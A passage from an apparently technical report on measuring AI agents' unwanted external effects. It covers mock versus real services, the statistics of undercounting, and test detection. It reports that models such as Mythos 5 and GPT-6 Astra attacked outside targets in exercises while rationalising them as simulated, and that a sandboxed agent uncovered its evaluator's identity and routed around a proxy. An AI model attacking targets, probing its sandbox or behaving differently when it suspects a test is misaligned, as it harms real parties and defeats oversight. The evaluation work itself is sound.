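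A falling rate may reflect better recognition of tests rather than safer agents. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test only 2% of the time, and the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognizing tests.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. The 32% rate is therefore hard to apply to real services, although the attacks still broke the exercise's rules. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the model often attacked after reasoning about scope and sometimes wrote that attacking an outsider was in scope.

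GPT-5.5's rate was 0%, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, not because it considered the attack wrong. The rate might have been different if signing up for the service had been easier.

### What gives a test away

Removing every clue that a service is simulated is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was and why. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes what it worked out:

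- AISI's name, from domain names and security certificates.
- An employee's full name, from a username in the network settings.
- A timeline of AISI's research, from a list of over a thousand model names that one request returned.

The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other routes. When they hid AISI's internal addresses behind a proxy, the agent connected directly to outside services and read the name from those services' certificates.

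An agent processing an invoice has less reason to investigate whether its environment is real, but some agents do so without being asked. Anthropic's internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (units of text) testing whether the internet was real. The certificates of a proxy that decrypts traffic are one likely clue. Deleting revealing information isn't enough, because an unusually empty machine can also suggest a test, so realistic mocks also need old messages and half-finished work.

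Even a real service can look fake to an agent. When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, the model treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation in 12% of its answers, although that was the actual year.

### Simulated users

Many mock tests also use a language model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this practice on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps customers with airline bookings and shop orders. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language-model simulators, keeping the agent, tasks and grading the same.

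The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the details at once and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated customers matched people on a scale from 0 to 100, combining behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Some simulators came closer to people on success rates alone. With tasks grouped by difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. The difference was 17.2 points for GPT-5.1, a newer model, so choosing a more capable model doesn't guarantee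 a more realistic customer.

The study measured success, not unwanted effects, but the same differences could change what a ledger records. A simulated bookkeeper might give the right invoice number immediately. A real bookkeeper might give the wrong number, notice after the charge and demand a refund, which adds two writes absent from the simulated conversation. Real customers may differ from the simulators even more than the participants did, because the participants were paid to play a part.

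### Excuse or reasonable inference?

Suppose an agent treats a mock service as simulated in 60% of runs. It makes an unwanted write in half of those runs and in 5% of the others, for an overall rate of 32%. What rate should the evaluator expect on the real service?

The mock's ledger is identical whether the agent takes risks because it believes the service is simulated or chooses the action first and calls the service simulated to justify it. In the first case, the rate should fall on a service that the agent recognises as real. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found simulation awareness in only 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If the agent in the example mistook the real service for a simulation that rarely, its rate there would be about 5%. In the second case, the agent could do the same on the real service, and the rate could stay near 32%.

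For Mythos 5, the evidence mostly supports the second explanation. Signs that the situation was real changed what it wrote much more than what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as its attack went on. But when a language model reviewed the tool results from 25 of these replays, it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18, and evidence for a link in only 1.

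Other results show that an agent's behaviour can depend on whether it believes the target is real. Anthropic's internal research model backed away from a real company in only 5.5% of replays, but did so in all of them when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Attacking a simulated target is also reasonable in an exercise designed for it. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards assuming a target is simulated when they are unsure, because so many of their training tasks are simulations. It still considers this habit worrying, because an agent that can't reliably recognise a real service may harm one by mistake.

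An evaluator therefore shouldn't subtract harmful runs from the count just because the agent called the service simulated. For Mythos 5, that would discard most of the evidence. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the evidence doesn't show how much lower the rate would be with a real service, so it is better to report the rate from the mock alongside the share of harmful runs in which the agent said the service was simulated.

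Neither team measured the same task on both a mock and a real service. The nearest comparison is between AISI's July incident, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, and AISI's simulation, where the rate was 60%. But the simulated runs began with a summary of failed attempts, which may have pushed agents towards desperate methods. An accidental duplicate charge after a timeout may depend less on whether the agent thinks the customer is real, but these experiments didn't test that.

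### Varying realism while the task stays fixed

An evaluator can test an agent's reaction to a mock by changing how real the service appears and nothing else. Liu and colleagues propose a similar method for studying the gap between simulation and reality: change what the agent observes while keeping the correct action the same. For the invoice task, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. **Prepare three versions of the mock.** One has obvious signs of a test, such as "mock" in its addresses. One has ordinary addresses, plausible customers and a history of old messages. The third is the same as the second, but the instructions also state that the accounts belong to real people. Since every request still goes to the mock, the statement puts nobody at risk.
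2. **Keep everything else the same.** Use the same invoice, permissions, timeouts and grading. Put each clue at the same point in the run, because a warning can lose its effect within a few turns.
3. **Vary permission separately.** Run each version with and without an instruction not to contact anyone except the customer. Otherwise, a statement that the colleagues are real may also sound like an instruction to leave them alone.
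4. **Check whether the clues worked.** Search the agent's reasoning for statements about simulations and tests. Then give copies of the unfinished transcript to the same model and ask whether the service is real and what the task is for. Asking the original agent could change what it does next. Vary the wording, since Anthropic and AISI both found that it affected the answers.
5. **Run enough attempts.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unwanted writes from 10% to 20% of runs, the evaluator needs about 200 runs of each version.
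6. **Compare the ledgers.** Count attempts, completed writes and unfinished tasks, because an agent that suspects a trap may simply do less.

| Agent's stated belief | Unwanted writes as the service looks more real | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stay about the same | Belief has little effect, so the mock's rate is more likely to carry over |
| Changes | Fall | An obvious mock overstates the rate on services the agent recognises as real |
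| Changes | Rise | An obvious mock understates the rate, perhaps because the agent suspects a test |
| Stays the same | Stay about the same | The clues may have failed, so the test doesn't settle the question |

The agent may notice something that the evaluator overlooked in even the most realistic mock. For a few low-risk tasks, the evaluator can add runs on the live service, using only accounts, cards and inboxes they own and blocking messages to anyone else. If the number of unwanted writes differs greatly between the live service and the realistic mock, the evaluator can check the transcripts to see whether the agent responded to a technical difference or to a sign that the service was real.

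## Estimating how much a measurement missed

An evaluator who has recorded 30 external effects can count the ones the records missed only by checking the records against a complete effect ledger. Without a ledger, the evaluator has to estimate the number, and every estimation method relies on assumptions that agents and services can break.

### Recall and precision

Let *N* be the number of effects that the services carried out, *M* the number that a measurement recorded, and *C* the number of recorded effects that match a real one. Recall is *C*/*N*, the share of real effects that the measurement recorded. Precision is *C*/*M*, the share of recorded effects that really happened. An evaluator who knows both can calculate *N* from *M*, because *N* = *M* × precision ÷ recall.

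Recall means little without precision. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, calls a result that gives only recall "half a claim". In its example, a program that removes secrets from records could achieve perfect recall by removing everything, but that would also destroy the evidence.

Trofimov and Novikov's rule for finding repeated calls had a precision of 91% but found only 41% of the harm. Counting every browser request as an effect would instead give very low precision, because most requests only load pages and images or track visitors.

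A correct total doesn't prove that recall or precision is high. Suppose the first charge request in the invoice run had been lost. The services would have carried out four writes: one charge, one receipt, one email and one chat post. A recorder on the network would also have shown four requests, but they would have included the lost charge and not the receipt. Recall and precision would both be 75%.

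### Five measurements of the invoice run

The table compares five measurements of the original invoice run, which had six external effects, three of them unwanted. It assumes that all the tools run inside the sandbox.

| Measurement | Effects shown | Recall | Unwanted effects among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local diff | 0 | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Tool-call log | 2, plus 1 unknown | 33% | 1 of 3 |
| Traffic at the sandbox edge | 4 | 67% | 2 of 3 |
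| Mock with no timeouts or receipts | 3 | 50% | 1 of 3 |
| The services' own records | 6 | 100% | 3 of 3 |

The local diff covers only the sandbox. The tool-call log confirms the second charge and the email, but it doesn't show whether the first charge, which timed out, went through. It also omits the script's chat post and the receipts. Someone reading the log would see one confirmed charge and might not realise that it was the duplicate. The traffic recording also captures the chat post and the first charge, though the evaluator still has to confirm that charge. It doesn't capture the receipts.

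The mock records everything it carries out, so its recall is 100% for its own run. But that run has only three effects, because nothing times out and the mock sends no receipts. Better recording would not capture effects that the mock never produces, so the evaluator has to change the mock or compare it with runs on a live service.

### Planting known effects

One way to estimate recall without a ledger is seeding, which means planting effects in advance and counting how many the measurement detects. A colleague could send emails to test inboxes, make test-mode charges and post in a private channel, then hide the list from whoever does the search.

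Suppose the colleague plants 40 effects and the search finds 30 of them, which suggests a recall of 75%. If the search also found 60 real effects that nobody planted, the estimated total is 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80, so it probably missed about 20. With only 40 planted effects, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 60% to 86%, so the true total could be anywhere from about 70 to 100.

This calculation assumes that planted effects are as easy to find as real ones. Suppose the 40 planted effects are ten emails, ten charges, ten chat posts and ten automatic receipts, and the search misses only the receipts. Overall recall is still 75%, but it is 100% for three kinds of effect and zero for the fourth. The 60 real effects therefore can't be used to estimate how many real receipts the search missed. An evaluator should plant several examples of each kind, including effects from scripts and scheduled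 jobs, and report recall separately for each kind.

Planted test cases make a detector look too good when they resemble the cases used to build it. In *ClawBench*, Zhang and colleagues' software blocked the marked request in every human reference run, but annotators had identified those requests by doing the same tasks by hand. The result doesn't show how well the software handles an agent that does a task differently.

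Finding a handful of known cases is also weak evidence that a search has high recall. Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents the company already knew about. Even if those four had been a random sample of incidents, a search with a recall of only 47% would find all four about 5% of the time.

Seeding can also reveal false alarms if the evaluator includes some runs known to have no effects. Trofimov and Novikov's checks with known answers showed that their tool had reported deletions that never happened. Empty snapshots had caused these errors.

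### Comparing two detectors

An evaluator can also estimate the total from the overlap between two detectors. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of animals in an area. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a traffic recording shows 12 effects, an audit log shows 10, and 8 appear in both. The log contains 8 of the 12 effects in the recording, so its recall is about 67%. Since the log contains 10 effects, the total number of effects is about 10 ÷ 0.67 = 15. The general formula is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap, which gives 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The recording and the log show 14 different effects between them, so there is probably one that neither found.

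The formula assumes that an effect missed by one detector is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In the invoice run, the tool-call log confirms two effects, and the traffic recording shows four, including those two. The formula gives 2 × 4 ÷ 2 = 4. The true total is six, and the estimate is too low because neither detector can show the receipts.

The formula can also overestimate. The customer's test inbox contains three of the effects (the email and the two receipts), and only the email is also among the four effects in the traffic recording. The formula then gives 3 × 4 ÷ 1 = 12, twice the true number. Together the two detectors show all six effects, but because they overlap so little, the formula implies that they missed six more.

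*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) provides data for testing the formula. One language-model judge read the record of an agent's actions and its final message. A second judge couldn't see that record but could inspect the files, applications or websites the agent left behind. Both judges used the same definition of harm. Independent checks of the system or human labels showed which runs were harmful. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the paper's counts.

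| Agent's tasks | Known harms | Both judges | State judge only | Record judge only | Neither | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 42 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Desktop | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 48 |
| **All** | **127** | **66** | **33** | **10** | **18** | **114** |

Together, the two judges found 109 of the 127 harms. They missed 18, but the formula gives an estimate of only 5. Most of the error comes from the desktop tasks, where the state judge caught 33 of the 41 harms that the record judge found but only 6 of the 20 that the record judge missed. Some harms were hard for both judges to recognise, perhaps partly because both used the same language model.

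The state judge also missed harm when it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed, although the record contained the delete command. It missed a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, because it inspected the system before the keylogger had produced any output. The record judge missed harms that looked like routine work, such as copying data to an unexpected place.

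Detectors that draw on different sources therefore work best, and the evaluator should keep them separate. When Setia and colleagues gave a single judge both kinds of evidence for 150 desktop runs, it inspected the system less, making 12.6 tool calls per run compared with the state judge's 24.1. Flagging a run when either of the separate judges reported harm caught 86% of the known harms, compared with 78% for the state judge alone and 60% for the record judge alone. It also produced 15 false alarms on 86 harmless desktop runs, up from 6 for the record judge alone.

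False alarms and matching errors also distort the estimate. If two of the 12 effects in the first example were false alarms that appeared only in the traffic recording, removing them would lower the estimate from 15 to 12.5. If the evaluator missed two matches between the audit log and the recording, the overlap would fall from 8 to 6 and the estimate would rise to 20. Shared identifiers, such as charge numbers, help prevent matching errors.

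A pair of detectors cannot find effects in runs that nobody searched, such as the batch of transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed. Before estimating recall, the evaluator should compare the list of runs with an independent record, such as the model provider's usage bill.

### Checking a random sample of runs

If the services keep good records but checking all of them would take too long, the evaluator can check a random sample of runs by hand. Suppose a measurement recorded 600 effects in 1,000 runs. The evaluator checks 50 of those runs, in which the measurement had recorded 30 effects. The services' records show 40 effects for those 50 runs, and 28 effects appear in both lists.

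Recall in the sample is 28 ÷ 40 = 70%, and precision is 28 ÷ 30 = 93%. Applying these rates to the 600 effects reported across all 1,000 runs gives an estimated total of 600 × 0.93 ÷ 0.70, or about 800 effects. The estimate depends on how complete the services' records are, since any effect missing from them is also missing from the 40.

A small random sample works poorly for rare effects. A random sample of 12 of AISI's 122 runs would have had about a one-in-three chance of including none of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions.

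The evaluator can use the available time better by checking every run that a detector flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose detectors flag 100 of 1,000 runs, and the evaluator also checks 90 of the other 900. If three of those 90 contain an effect that the detectors missed, about 30 of the 900 probably do. The 95% interval is wide, from about 10 to 84 runs, but the estimate includes effects that every detector missed, which capture-recapture may not.

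Hand checks that involve judging harm also need more than one reviewer. Trofimov and Novikov had two language models label 200 episodes independently, and for 31 of them the models disagreed about whether there was a harmful action. Reviewers should record what happened before judging harm, so that such disagreements don't change the count of effects.

### Reporting zero or a few effects

The rate of unwanted effects can be above zero even if *n* runs show none. If each run has a probability *p* of causing one, the probability that *n* independent runs cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*. With 300 clean runs, for example, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

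Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, and calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes exactly 299 clean trials. Clean results are much weaker evidence about rarer harm. In one of Kaur's examples, a model produces no harmful output in 520 trials. That result is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two rates.

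Kaur also points out that an observed rate depends on the scoring method as well as the model. For external effects, the upper bound therefore has to account for recall, *R*, the probability that the measurement flags an affected run. With *n* apparently clean runs, the bound is 3/(*nR*). If *R* is one half, 300 such runs support a bound of about 2%, not 1%. If *R* is zero, as it is when a sandbox diff is used to look for a card charge, no number of clean runs can support a bound.

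The bound also assumes the runs are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 12 tasks ten times, and runs of the same task tend to go wrong together, with a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 to allow for this, so the 120 runs carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. If all 120 are clean, the upper bound is about 9%, compared with 2.5% if the runs were independent.

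When the evaluator finds a few affected runs, a Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the rate. With *p* as the observed rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Wilson interval never includes rates below zero, unlike the simpler "plus or minus" interval. In AISI's case, 10 of 122 runs were affected, which gives a rate of 8.2% with a 95% interval of 4.5–14.4%.

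This interval is unreliable and probably too narrow, because some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind and their runs were therefore not independent. The overall rate also combines seven models that behaved differently.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% range if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
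| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | Below about 7% |

The 8.2% depends on the proportions in which the models were tested as well as on how each model behaved, so an evaluator should report each model separately. The evaluator should also say which runs shared accounts, files or messages. If several affected runs followed one agent's instructions, it also helps to give the rate with those runs counted as one group.

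### Weighting effects by severity and reach

A plain count gives a misplaced chat post and a duplicate charge the same weight. It also includes a package upload as one effect, even if 15 systems install the package, unless the evaluator lists each installation. The 19 actions AISI counted ranged from public notes for other agents to an attempt to insert malicious code into a real project, so the total is a poor measure of how serious they were.

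One solution is to weight each effect by severity and calculate recall from the weights. In the invoice run, suppose the evaluator gives the duplicate charge a weight of 10, and the chat post and second receipt a weight of 1 each. The tool-call log and the mock each show one of these three unwanted effects, so the plain recall for unwanted effects is 33% for both. But the log shows the duplicate charge, so its weighted recall is 10/12, or 83%. The mock shows only the chat post, so its weighted recall is 1/12, or 8%.

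The result can change again if the evaluator multiplies each weight by the number of people affected. The chat post then counts for 8 because eight colleagues read it. The total rises to 19, and the weighted recall becomes 53% for the log and 42% for the mock. Neither set of weights is objectively correct, since they reflect how bad the evaluator thinks each effect is. The evaluator should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the unweighted counts as well.

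*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids such weights by giving an agent zero for a task if it breaks any of the benchmark's 125 rules against particular actions. This works well for deciding whether a run passed, because an agent can't make up for a leaked file by doing the rest of the job well. But the score can't be used to measure damage, since an agent gets zero whether it leaks one file or fifty.

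### Why an undercount can't carry over to another service

Correcting every count by the same factor, such as doubling all counts from tool-call logs, wouldn't work because the share of effects missed varies by type of task. In Setia and colleagues' results, the judge that read the agent's record had a recall of 68% on command-line tasks, 23% on browser tasks and 67% on desktop tasks. It found 5 of the 22 harms in the browser tasks. An evaluator who corrected that count using the command-line recall would estimate only about 7 harms.

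The same log can correspond to different numbers of effects, depending on the external service and its settings. For example, if two companies use the same agent and payment processor but only one has switched on automatic receipts, that company can have more effects for the same log.

No published study appears to have compared sandbox diffs, tool-call logs, recorded traffic, mocks and services' own records on the same tasks. Setia and colleagues compared only two kinds of evidence, and their tasks involved files, browsers and desktop applications, not external services.

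Ye and colleagues come closer in one respect, because they recorded the agent's actions, the mock services' audit logs and final snapshots for the same runs. They gave a language-model judge the full transcript and the grading code, and the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their combined system had found. Human reviewers, who didn't know which system had flagged each case, agreed that all 12 were violations.

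The 44% miss rate came from how the judge read the evidence, not from information missing from the transcripts. When Ye and colleagues gave the judge the audit logs as well, it missed the same 12 of the 27 violations and raised two false alarms. The combined system found those 12 by checking tool calls against fixed rules. The 27 include only violations that the combined system detected, and there may have been others.

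An evaluator who needs to correct a count has to estimate recall for the particular service, account settings, agent software and kind of effect. If any of these changes, the evaluator can quickly check whether the old estimate still holds by planting a few known effects again.
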